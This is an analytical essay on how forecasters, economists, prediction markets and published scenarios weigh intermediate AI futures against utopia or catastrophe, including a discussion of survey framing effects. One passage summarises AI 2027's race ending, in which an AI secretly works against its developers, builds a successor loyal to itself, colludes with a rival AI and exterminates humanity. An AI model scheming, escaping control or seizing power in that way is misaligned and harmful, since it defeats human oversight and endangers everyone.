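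Assuming rapid progress multiplies the experts' estimate of the risk of catastrophe by five, but only to 10% this century. That is slightly below the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave to the same kind of event without assuming rapid progress. The panels had different members, so the difference does not show that anyone became less worried. In written comments, some LEAP panelists said they expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity, which may be one reason the estimate was not higher.

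LEAP's closest forecast to the good extreme is one of economic growth. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, under rapid progress, the median expert expected 5% growth in 2050 and gave a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% growth, in about 14 at 5% and in about seven at 10%. If we use growth of at least 10% as a stand-in for radical flourishing, and the deaths of a tenth of humanity as a stand-in for the worst outcomes, at least 80% of the probability is left for the middle.

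These stand-ins are crude. A catastrophe with billions of survivors could itself be intermediate, and fast growth need not lead to anything like paradise, so 80% is too low in these respects. But the calculation also leaves out outcomes that would lower the figure, namely a peaceful but permanent loss of human control and any flourishing that comes after 2050 or doesn't appear in GDP. Those outcomes would together need a lot of probability to bring the middle share below half.

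### A turbulent middle

Intermediate futures may still include serious harm from AI. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. A single airliner crash could kill 50 people, so such an event could be far smaller than the catastrophes above. If one happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it will come by 2035. They most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

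Political damage could be larger and last longer. In an unconditional forecast, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040. Under rapid progress, the same panel gave roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies on that list (the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian by 2040. Those who gave higher figures pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. A world with two more large dictatorships, half a million deaths a year from diseases that killed 2.5 million in 2023, and an economy that doubles every 14 years would clearly differ from the present, but it would be hard to describe as either doom or utopia, at least while people could still remove the dictators.

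Gains would also be uneven. The median expert expected emerging and developing economies, which grew 4.4% in 2025, to grow only about 6% in 2050 even with rapid AI progress. That is close to their growth rate in the 2000s. Some panelists thought that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity to high-productivity jobs. Many also doubted that gains in US life expectancy would be shared equally across income groups.

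### What economists expect

Economists were more conservative still. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Economists on average gave a 47% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a scenario of moderate AI progress and 14% that it would match one of rapid progress, leaving 39% for slow progress. Even in the moderate scenario, AI runs semi-autonomous laboratories and completes coding tasks that would take a person five days. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%, so the economists' modest growth forecasts don't come from an unusually low opinion of the technology.

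All three scenarios describe what AI can do, not whether people end up better off, so the 47% is not the probability of an intermediate future. The economists' forecasts for a rapid-progress world, where by 2030 AI performs at the level of a highly competent chief executive and robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people, are more informative. The median economist expected the US economy in that world to grow by 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. The last ten-year period with faster growth was 1992 to 2001. The extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

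Median forecasts can hide extreme possibilities. If a forecaster gave 30% to collapse, 30% to explosive growth and 40% to something ordinary, the median would still look ordinary. The economists also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. For growth in 2050 under rapid progress, the range was 1.0% to 7.0%. The top of that range is below the 10% growth to which LEAP's experts gave a one-in-ten chance, although LEAP's question covered all advanced economies and the economists' question covered only the United States.

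The economists' rapid-progress forecast combines modest growth with a large social change. The share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or some 10 million jobs. The richest tenth of Americans would own 80% of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939. Whether this counts as "on balance good" depends on how one weighs a bigger economy against a much more unequal one, and economists would differ on that.

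Their main reason for expecting limited growth was that powerful technology spreads slowly and meets bottlenecks. Electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. A commenter on the study objected that economists were treating AI as a tool for speeding up existing work, when robots could let people redesign whole warehouses, factories and farms. Some respondents doubted that GDP would mean much in a radically changed world, where the United States might no longer exist. Low growth forecasts are therefore good evidence that most economists don't expect explosive growth, but weaker evidence about extinction or paradise, which GDP measures badly.

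### Five Worlds on Metaculus and Manifold

A few forecasting questions ask people to divide 100% among the five complete futures described by Aaronson and Barak, three of which are intermediate. On Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), 230 forecasters in July 2025 gave the intermediate worlds a total of 63.6% (11.8% for AI-Fizzle, 27.1% for Futurama and 24.7% for AI-Dystopia). They gave 20% to Singularia (utopia under benevolent AI) and 16.5% to Paperclipalypse (extinction).

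By November 2025 Metaculus had Futurama at 30.6%, AI-Dystopia at 24.4% and Singularia at 19%. The other two worlds shared the remaining 26%, and neither ranked in the top three, so each had at most 19%. That puts AI-Fizzle between 7% and 19% and the middle share between 62% and 74%. The middle share had probably changed little since July, and it can't have fallen by more than about two points.

The July total of 64% includes AI-Dystopia, which is intermediate only if people can eventually escape from it. The Metaculus question does not separate temporary from permanent oppression. If every forecaster who chose AI-Dystopia had permanent tyranny in mind, the total would drop to 39%. The intermediate share on Metaculus is therefore between 39% and 64%, and may not be a majority.

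Manifold, a website where people bet with play money, has two markets on the same five worlds. The price of an outcome serves as its probability. In December 2025, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had 77 traders and gave the three intermediate worlds a total of 55%. *Which AI future will we get?* had 69 traders and gave them a total of 51%. The table compares these prices with earlier ones, ordered by number of traders.

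| Market | Traders | AI-Fizzle | Futurama | AI-Dystopia | Singularia | Paperclipalypse | Middle share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI world | 73 | 10% | 30% | 10% | 43% | 7% | 50% |
| Which AI world | 77 | 10% | 36% | 9% | 38% | 7% | 55% |
| Which AI future | 44 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 23% | 22% | 54% |
| Which AI future | 51 | 20% | 22% | 9% | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| Which AI future | 55 | 0.7% | 38% | 18% | 34% | 9% | 57% |
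| Which AI future | 69 | 6% | 36% | 9% | 19% | 30% | 51% |

The totals stay within seven points of each other, but the probabilities of individual worlds vary much more. Manifold gave AI-Dystopia 31% when the question had 44 traders and 9% when it had 51. It gave Paperclipalypse 9% with 55 traders and 30% with 69. A few determined traders can move the price a long way in markets this small, so the rise in Paperclipalypse doesn't show that the danger tripled. The steadiness of the totals could also be partly luck.

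Both markets give less to the middle than Metaculus does, and more to the two extremes combined. A likely reason is that Manifold's deadline is 2150 and Metaculus's is 2050, which allows another century for utopia or extinction to happen. Someone with no opinion who split 100% evenly over the five worlds would give the middle 60%, so a total near 60% is weak evidence that forecasters have thought hard about the question. Hadshar's summary of the 2022 tournament lists a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for human extinction from AI by 2100, whereas Paperclipalypse had 16.5% by 2050 in July 2025. An eightfold rise for a deadline half a century earlier is hard to explain by a change of opinion alone, though forecasters may have become more worried in between.

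### Why a bet on 2150 is a weak incentive

Betting markets can be accurate because people who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it, but this works badly when the profit is far away. If Futurama trades at 30% and a trader is confident that the right figure is 60%, the trader can expect to double their stake on average by buying. But the payout comes in 2150, about 124 years after the December 2025 prices, so the expected return is less than 0.6% a year. With a 2050 deadline it would be about 2.9%. The same play money could earn more in a few weeks on an election or a football match. A trader can sell early, but then the profit depends on other people changing their minds, not on what happens with AI. The creator of the *Which AI world* market also writes that both 2050 and 2150 are too late for profit-seeking bets.

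Metaculus users earn points for accuracy instead of placing bets, so they have no stakes locked up. But they can't earn points on the question about the five worlds until it resolves on 1 January 2050, and until then a forecaster loses nothing by leaving an old answer unchanged.

A trader who cares only about winnings should never buy Paperclipalypse, however likely it seems, because nobody collects if humanity goes extinct. Play money would presumably be worth little in a utopia too. Both effects should lower the prices of the extremes and raise the middle share. Yet Paperclipalypse reached 30% on one of the markets, which suggests that many traders were betting to express an opinion.

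The rules for settling the markets further weaken the link between their probabilities and what actually happens. Manifold's moderators are supposed to settle the *Which AI world* market according to their opinion in 2150. The *Which AI future* market's creator calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market, and plans to use its own probabilities to guide the final decision unless they seem mistaken or manipulated. Traders can then profit by guessing what other traders will believe. Reciprocal scoring in the 2022 tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another, but it paid them within a reasonable time and collected their own forecasts separately.

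## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

The probabilities are good evidence that most forecasters are not convinced that AI will lead to either paradise or catastrophe. They are much weaker evidence on whether the probability forecasters give to intermediate outcomes is nearer 55% or 75%, because offering them different answer options could have changed it by that much. Forecasters have also often underestimated how fast AI improves, though the speed of progress is a separate question from its eventual outcome.

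The probabilities given to intermediate outcomes are suspiciously close to an even split across the available answers. AI Impacts and Metaculus both offered five answers, three of them intermediate, so an even split would give intermediate outcomes 60%. AI researchers gave them 61% in 2022 and 68% in 2023, and Metaculus forecasters gave them 64% in July 2025.

### The pull of an even split

Partition dependence is the tendency of stated probabilities to drift towards an even split over the options a question offers. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed it by describing one event in two ways. Some people judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that it will be or it won't. Others judged the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven.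 The median answers of University of Chicago undergraduates were 30% for the first wording and 15% for the second, according to a review by Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) in *Experimental Business Research Volume III*. The second figure is close to the 14% that an even split over seven days would give.

Fox and Rottenstreich's explanation is that people start from equal chances and then adjust too little for what they know. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. The medians for the Sunday question were 24% and 15%. In another weather question, the second kind of wording implied a starting point of five in seven instead of one in two, and the median rose from 60% to 71%, which shows that such wordings don't simply lower people's estimates. But most effects were smaller than in 2003,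 and two tests about share prices found no clear effect. Partition dependence seems to be real but to vary a lot in strength from question to question.

It also affects people who assess probabilities for a living. In Fox and Clemen's *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), members of the Decision Analysis Society estimated the probability that their society's membership in five years would fall in each of five ranges. For half of them, only the top range was above 1,000, and they gave it a median probability of 12%. For the other half, four of the ranges were above 1,000, and they gave those four a median total of 27%.

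The effect is weaker when people know more about the subject. Fox and Clemen also asked business students where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. For the Jakarta index, which the students knew almost nothing about, the median probability of a close at 4,000 or below was 25% when that range was one of four options, and 75% when it was divided into three of the four. Splitting the probability evenly among the options gives exactly those figures. For the more familiar NASDAQ, the medians were 25% and 50%.

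The effect depends on giving each possibility a separate answer, not just mentioning it. Fox and Clemen asked for the chance that a school other than Wharton would top the next business school ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that single answer did not raise the probability people gave, but giving each school a separate answer did. The AI surveys likewise had separate boxes for "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

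### What other answer options could have done

Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, treat a stated probability as a mixture of what the person really believes and an even split:

stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × even split

The weight w ranges from 0, where the options have no influence, to 100%, where the person only splits the probability evenly among them. The earlier experiments give a rough estimate of w. Between the two versions of the membership question, the even split for "more than 1,000" rose by 60 points, from 20% to 80%, while the median answer rose by 15, a quarter as much, so w was about 25%. The same calculation gives 50% for the NASDAQ and 100% for Jakarta.

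On this model, the five options pulled the probability that AI researchers gave to intermediate outcomes in 2023 down towards 60%. The researchers gave 68%, but their underlying belief would be 71% with a w of 25%, and 76% with a w of 50%. A different set of options would have pulled their answers towards a different figure, as the table shows.

| Answer options | Even split gives the middle | Middle share if w is 25% | Middle share if w is 50% |
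|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, of which five are intermediate | 71% | 71% | 74% |
| Five, of which three are intermediate (as asked) | 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Four, without "more or less neutral" | 50% | 66% | 63% |
| Three, of which one is intermediate | 33% | 61% | 55% |

With a single middle option between two extremes, intermediate outcomes would have received 7 to 13 percentage points less. They would still have had a majority in 2023, but their 2022 share would have fallen from 61% to between 48% and 54%. The 2023 figure would fall below half only if the weight w were more than two thirds. One could argue for a weight that high, since nobody knows as much about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as business students know about the NASDAQ. But it can't be much higher, because if w were above 80%, even researchers who were certain of an intermediate outcome would have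 given it less than 68%.

No set of answer options is neutral. A single middle answer would group a comfortable century with a miserable one, while seven answers would require distinctions within the middle that few people have thought about. AI Impacts used the same five answers in 2022 and 2023, so its surveys can't show how much the choice of options affected the results. Giving three options to a random half of the next sample and seven to the other half would measure this effect fairly cheaply.

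Several features of the researchers' answers are hard to explain as an even split of probability across the five options. They gave "extremely bad" 9% and "on balance good" 29%, whereas an even split would give each 20%. More than a third gave no probability to at least one of the extremes. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll, the most cited AI authors gave the three middle options a combined 72%, while people at conferences on artificial general intelligence gave them 49%, although both groups had the same five options.

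People may also group options before dividing a total among them. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe an experiment in which business students spread retirement savings over stocks, bonds and real estate, with two of the three offered by the same fictional vendor. Real estate got a median of 38% when it was its vendor's only option, but only 20% or 24% when it shared a vendor. A survey respondent who first split the future evenly into good, neutral and bad, and then halved the good and the bad, would give the three middle outcomes a total of 67%, almost exactly what AI Impacts found. But that respondent would give "more or less neutral" 33%, while the researchers surveyed gave it 21%.

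The Metaculus probabilities are harder to defend because they are close to an even split. Forecasters gave the five worlds 12%, 27%, 25%, 20% and 16.5%, all within about eight points of the 20% an even split would give. But strong opinions can cancel out in an average, so this doesn't prove that any forecaster split evenly.

Partition dependence persists when people bet. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013), by Sonnemann, Camerer and two colleagues, found it in the prices of a laboratory market and of a market on basketball and World Cup football. Prices for horse races and for bets on economic statistics fitted the same pattern. On Manifold, the middle share ranged from 50% to 57%, below the even split. If w was 25% there, the options raised the middle share, and the traders' underlying figure was between 47% and 56%.

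Partition dependence may also help explain why AI researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of only 9%, but gave extinction or similar disempowerment 14% to 19% when asked about that alone. An even split gives each outcome 20% when there are five options, but 50% when the question is whether one event will happen. A weight (w) of 18% to 35% on the even split would produce the whole difference, which is consistent with the 25% for the decision analysts. The medians fit less well. If every respondent had given the even split that much weight, the medians would have risen by five to ten points, but two of the three stayed at 5%. If the options were responsible, they must have influenced a minority strongly and most people hardly at all.

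### Percentages, odds and unclear assumptions

The format for giving a probability can matter even more than the options. In a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", next to examples of rare events such as a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller. The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show which caused the difference.

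This should alarm anyone who weighs the cost of preventing extinction against its probability. It matters little for the middle share, because even if the true figure were zero, respondents would have only five percentage points to reassign to other futures. Similarly, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%. The experts' estimate is about eight times higher, but the difference moves the upper limit on the middle share by less than three percentage points.

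Vague labels could move the share much further, especially at the good end. AI researchers gave "extremely good" outcomes a 23% probability. If half of that came from people who meant a prosperous century with much better medicine, the middle share would rise to about 80%. If a third of the 29% for "on balance good" came from people who meant something near paradise, it would fall to about 58%. No one has asked the respondents which they meant, and a sentence or two describing each label would have removed much of the doubt.

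The surveys also make different assumptions about the technology. Metaculus includes AI-Fizzle, which the AI Impacts question rules out. If we remove AI-Fizzle and rescale the other four worlds to 100%, the middle share on Metaculus falls from 64% to 59%, and the gap between it and the researchers' 68% widens from four points to nine.

It is also unclear what researchers imagine when they assume HLMI. AI Impacts asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists 2047 as the year the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50% for tasks, and 2110 for occupations. One would expect the dates to be similar, since an occupation consists of tasks.

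Grace and colleagues could not explain this gap of more than 60 years. One possibility they suggested is that people grow more cautious after thinking about particular jobs, which only the occupation question made them do. If so, many respondents may picture HLMI as weaker than its definition, perhaps as an excellent research assistant that still needs people. Their 68% would then partly refer to a weaker technology than the one scenario writers have in mind.

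Dates are also sensitive to whether a question asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent in the first group put a 50% chance 20 years away. In the second group, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years.

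### The dispute over LEAP's progress question

In November 2025 critics found that the Forecasting Research Institute had misreported one of the best-known results from LEAP, its expert panel. The institute had written that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. But the survey had asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that their answers were therefore not probabilities of the scenarios.

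The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and the chance of winning. A forecast that someone will get 55% of the vote may imply a 90% chance of victory. In an example from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%, well above the expert's own 23%.

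When a question asks for a share of panelists, the best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. If the 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists who would choose "rapid" in each case, an expert should answer with the weighted average, 36%, to minimise the squared error, or with 20%, the share in the more likely case, to minimise the absolute error. LEAP used squared errors, but few people would work out the best answer in the middle of a long survey. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread the question. Some of the answers are probably ordinary probabilities rather than estimated shares, and there is no way to tell which.

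The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question on the grounds that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and the panel's vote gives the organisers something definite to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger of the institute added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal granted both points but replied that a single number can't separate a panelist's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects rapid progress with 50% probability and trusts the panel could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal proposed asking for the plain probability first, then a question that can be scored.

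Bouchard also objected that the slowest of the three scenarios already included household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher, which Metaculus did not expect before mid-2032. Panelists who expected less progress than that had no option of their own, and the correction does not address this. A LEAP co-author replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, that the panel was sophisticated enough to know this, and that some respondents even thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That reply does not account enough for partition dependence, the tendency for people's probabilities to vary with how the options are divided, which Fox and Clemen found among professional decision analysts. A fourth option of near-stagnation would probably have received some probability just because it was listed.

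None of this affects the panel's most useful evidence about intermediate outcomes. LEAP's forecasts of AI's importance by 2040 come from a different question. For its forecasts of deaths, growth and life expectancy, LEAP asked panelists to assume slow or rapid progress, so those forecasts do not depend on how likely each scenario is.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* says that a later LEAP result was also presented without context. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark of superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, earlier than the median expert did, and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. The post left out a passage in the full report saying that forecasters disagreed about what the milestone would mean, partly because AI does well on data-rich questions about weather, sports and finance. Good Judgment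 sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down the result, but the omitted passage is in the institute's own report.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk had known answers, according to its post *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* They covered subjects from bioweapons and renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The superforecasters had greatly underestimated AI progress, giving probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to three benchmark results that then occurred. If the three results had been independent, the chance of all of them occurring would have been about 1 in 740. But better models raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so this is closer to one large mistake about the pace of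 AI than to three separate ones.

The institute's report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Their scores therefore give no clear reason to trust one group's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI (0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for experts) over the other's.

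People who follow AI closely have done better over shorter periods. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. The table shows a selection.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
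| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

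The benchmark forecasts are impressive, though people who answered late had much less far to extrapolate on FrontierMath, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% soon after the survey opened. Forecasts about the world outside the laboratory were worse. Revenue was almost twice the median forecast. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did so. Public concern, by contrast, grew much less than respondents had expected.

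That last error matters for the middle share because some LEAP panelists expect small AI disasters to alarm people and lead to protective rules before a large one happens. In 2025 AI improved about as fast as this group predicted or faster, and the public hardly reacted. One year without a major disaster is a weak test of how people would respond to one, but it is a reason not to count too heavily on an early reaction.

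### What faster progress means for the middle share

A forecaster who is wrong about when powerful AI arrives can still be right about what follows. The AI Impacts question assumes HLMI without giving a date, so its 68% does not change merely because HLMI comes in 2030 instead of 2047. Forecasts for a particular year do depend on timing. Suppose that every future without artificial general intelligence (AGI) is intermediate, and that the researchers' 68% applies to futures with it. LEAP's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI before 2040, which makes the probability of an intermediate future in 2040 about 94%. If the right chance of AGI is 60%, that probability falls to 81%, and if AGI is certain by then, it falls to 68%. Faster progress lowers the probability by making futures without AGI less likely, but it cannot push it below 68% unless people also change their minds about what happens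 after AGI arrives.

A fast transition might make intermediate outcomes less likely, because it leaves less time to make AI safe or to adapt laws and jobs. LEAP's experts put the risk of catastrophe five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, but even then they left most of the probability between the extremes. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 13 years earlier, but they also gave more probability to intermediate outcomes.

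However, these are the forecasters' own views about a faster world, and people who failed to foresee what AI could do may also fail to imagine what living with it would be like. The long gap between researchers' dates for tasks and for occupations suggests that many have not pictured HLMI very concretely. If stronger systems helped them picture it, the most likely change would be a rise in both extremes, since more capable AI could do more good and more harm. The two extremes together would have to rise from 32% to more than 50% for the researchers' middle share to fall below half.

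The respondents to the AI Digest survey may already have made part of that move. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 38% of researchers gave such outcomes 10% or more. There is only thin evidence that the people who best understood the pace of AI are also the most worried, and that their worry is therefore better founded. The AI Digest recruited most of its respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were probably already more worried than other AI professionals. Among the respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later.

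A good record of forecasting benchmarks is only indirect evidence that someone can predict how the AI transition will end. Scores on mathematics and programming tests follow trends that people can extrapolate from one year to the next. Whether humans keep control of much more capable systems, and who gains from them, depends on politics and technical problems, which have no comparable trends. No forecaster has a track record on such outcomes, because HLMI does not yet exist, and no one could score the forecasts after an extinction.

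## How often do published AI scenarios depict an intermediate outcome?

Published AI scenarios depict intermediate outcomes fairly often, but the most widely read ones do not. In an illustrative tally of six works, 36 of 68 endings (53%) are intermediate. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* (released in July 2026) have three endings between them, and none is intermediate.

The 53% means little on its own, because 51 of the 68 endings come from a single online list. Other reasonable ways of counting the same works give figures from 27% to 65%.

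### What an earlier review counted

The closest thing to a systematic count is a review of academic papers, *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). It covers 59 papers from the previous ten years that use scenarios to explore the future of a technology, selected from 555 records in the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library. Twenty-one of the papers are mainly about AI, and 20 of those were published in 2022 or later.

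For each paper, the reviewers recorded the technology, who wrote and evaluated the scenarios, what the scenarios contained, what they were for and how much outsiders took part. The type of ending was not a separate category, though it could fall under content. The review covers only full research articles from one library, which excludes websites such as *AI 2027* and reports by governments and think tanks.

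The 59 papers also have different aims from well-known scenarios. Barnett and colleagues found five main purposes: learning what people need from a technology, helping marginalised groups imagine their own futures, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating threats, and testing reactions to a product before its launch. None of these requires deciding how AI turns out for humanity.

The review also cites a distinction from futures research that helps explain the tally. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, explorative ones what can happen, and normative ones how to reach a particular target. *AI 2027* is mostly predictive, *AI 2040* is mostly normative, and the government and think-tank sets are explorative.

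### Rules for a small tally

The tally includes a work if someone has published it, AI plays a large part in the future it describes, and the account reaches either an end state or a stated date. Each ending gets one of four codes:

- **Catastrophe:** humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.
- **Utopia:** humanity in general flourishes far beyond anything in its history.
- **Intermediate:** the text clearly describes some other outcome.
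- **Unresolved:** the text leaves open which of the three it is.

A scenario that ends in tyranny counts as intermediate unless the text makes the tyranny permanent, which is also how AI-Dystopia is counted in the forecasters' totals. If a scenario stops at a particular date, its code describes the world on that date, even if things may later get better or worse.

| Work | Endings coded | Catastrophe | Intermediate | Utopia | Unresolved |
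|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *AI 2040* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Five Worlds of AI | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre for Future Generations | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| UK Government Office for Science | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| *60+ Possible Futures* | 51 | 12 | 25 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | **68** | **14** | **36** | **9** | **9** |

Six works are too few to represent everything people have written about the future of AI, and another coder would classify some of the endings differently. Most of the disagreements would be about *60+ Possible Futures*, which describes most of its futures in only two or three sentences.

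### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027. Researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, have found signs that their most advanced AI, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, which is plainly a catastrophe, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. The successor proves so useful to politicians and generals that they give it more and more authority. It then reaches a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which has also escaped human control, and a single AI replaces both. In mid-2030 this AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

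In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker AI whose reasoning people can read, and uses it to work out how to build trustworthy successors. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. By 2029 there are cures for many diseases, and poverty is disappearing even in developing countries. A bloodless revolution brings elections to China around 2030, and people begin to settle the solar system. This ending counts as a utopia in the tally because it describes the new age as "unimaginably amazing in almost every way".

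That code is open to doubt because, in the slowdown ending, wealth inequality soars, the government runs a surveillance system that some people would call dystopian, and the committee still controls the AIs. According to the text, the committee's members could plausibly give up this power eventually or use it to end democracy. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project goes further and describes the earlier scenario as a prediction of either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power".

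On that later reading, the slowdown ending is a second catastrophe. A cautious coder might prefer "unresolved". Under either label, the depicted share of intermediate outcomes stays at zero. Someone could code the ending as intermediate by weighing its inequality and surveillance against its cures and the end of poverty, but that label would fit poorly because humanity also sets out for the stars with superintelligent help.

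### AI 2040 and its long middle

*AI 2040* depicts a policy proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They make AI research public and move nearly all advanced chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the project, reports the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips.

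In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Billions of copies of this AI then spend several years working on how to make superintelligence safe, and on most other problems. Economic growth at times exceeds 100% a year. Everyone receives a dividend, which starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 and helps human governments plan humanity's future in space.

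*AI 2040* therefore counts as a utopia in the tally, although most of the story takes place before that ending. Its decade of negotiation, inspection and limited AI is much closer to an intermediate future, at least until the dividends become enormous. The AI Futures Project wrote in its launch post that it wanted to work events out step by step, but a tally of endings doesn't include the years in between.

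Even the date of the ending is partly a storytelling choice. According to Astral Codex Ten, superintelligence follows soon after the handover of some government powers to AI in 2040 "just for narrative flow". The post adds that if the AIs needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, people should give them the time. The team also moved most of the material on space into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried it would put off policymakers in Washington, so the main text has a less extravagant ending than the full work.

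Plan A does not present this future as the likely one. It calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", though it does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted it. Astral Codex Ten explains that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while other countries behave as the team would expect them to.

### Scenarios written for policymakers

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five scenarios for 2030, which they can use to check whether a policy would still work in different circumstances.

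| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to society | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Beats people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little disruption and little economic gain | Intermediate |
| Open Frontier | The same | Modest growth, considerable job losses, many harms that are hard to contain | Intermediate |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom with many new jobs, and people still involved in most tasks | Intermediate |
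| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses, with most of the profits going abroad | Intermediate |
| Take-Off | Beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses and severe risks from AI that does not act as intended | Unresolved |

The office gives no likelihoods, but it warns that without government action AI could cause "potentially even existential harms". The scenarios leave out any action by the British government because officials are supposed to add their own policies. The office notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention, so this omission makes the scenarios less likely to include a utopia.

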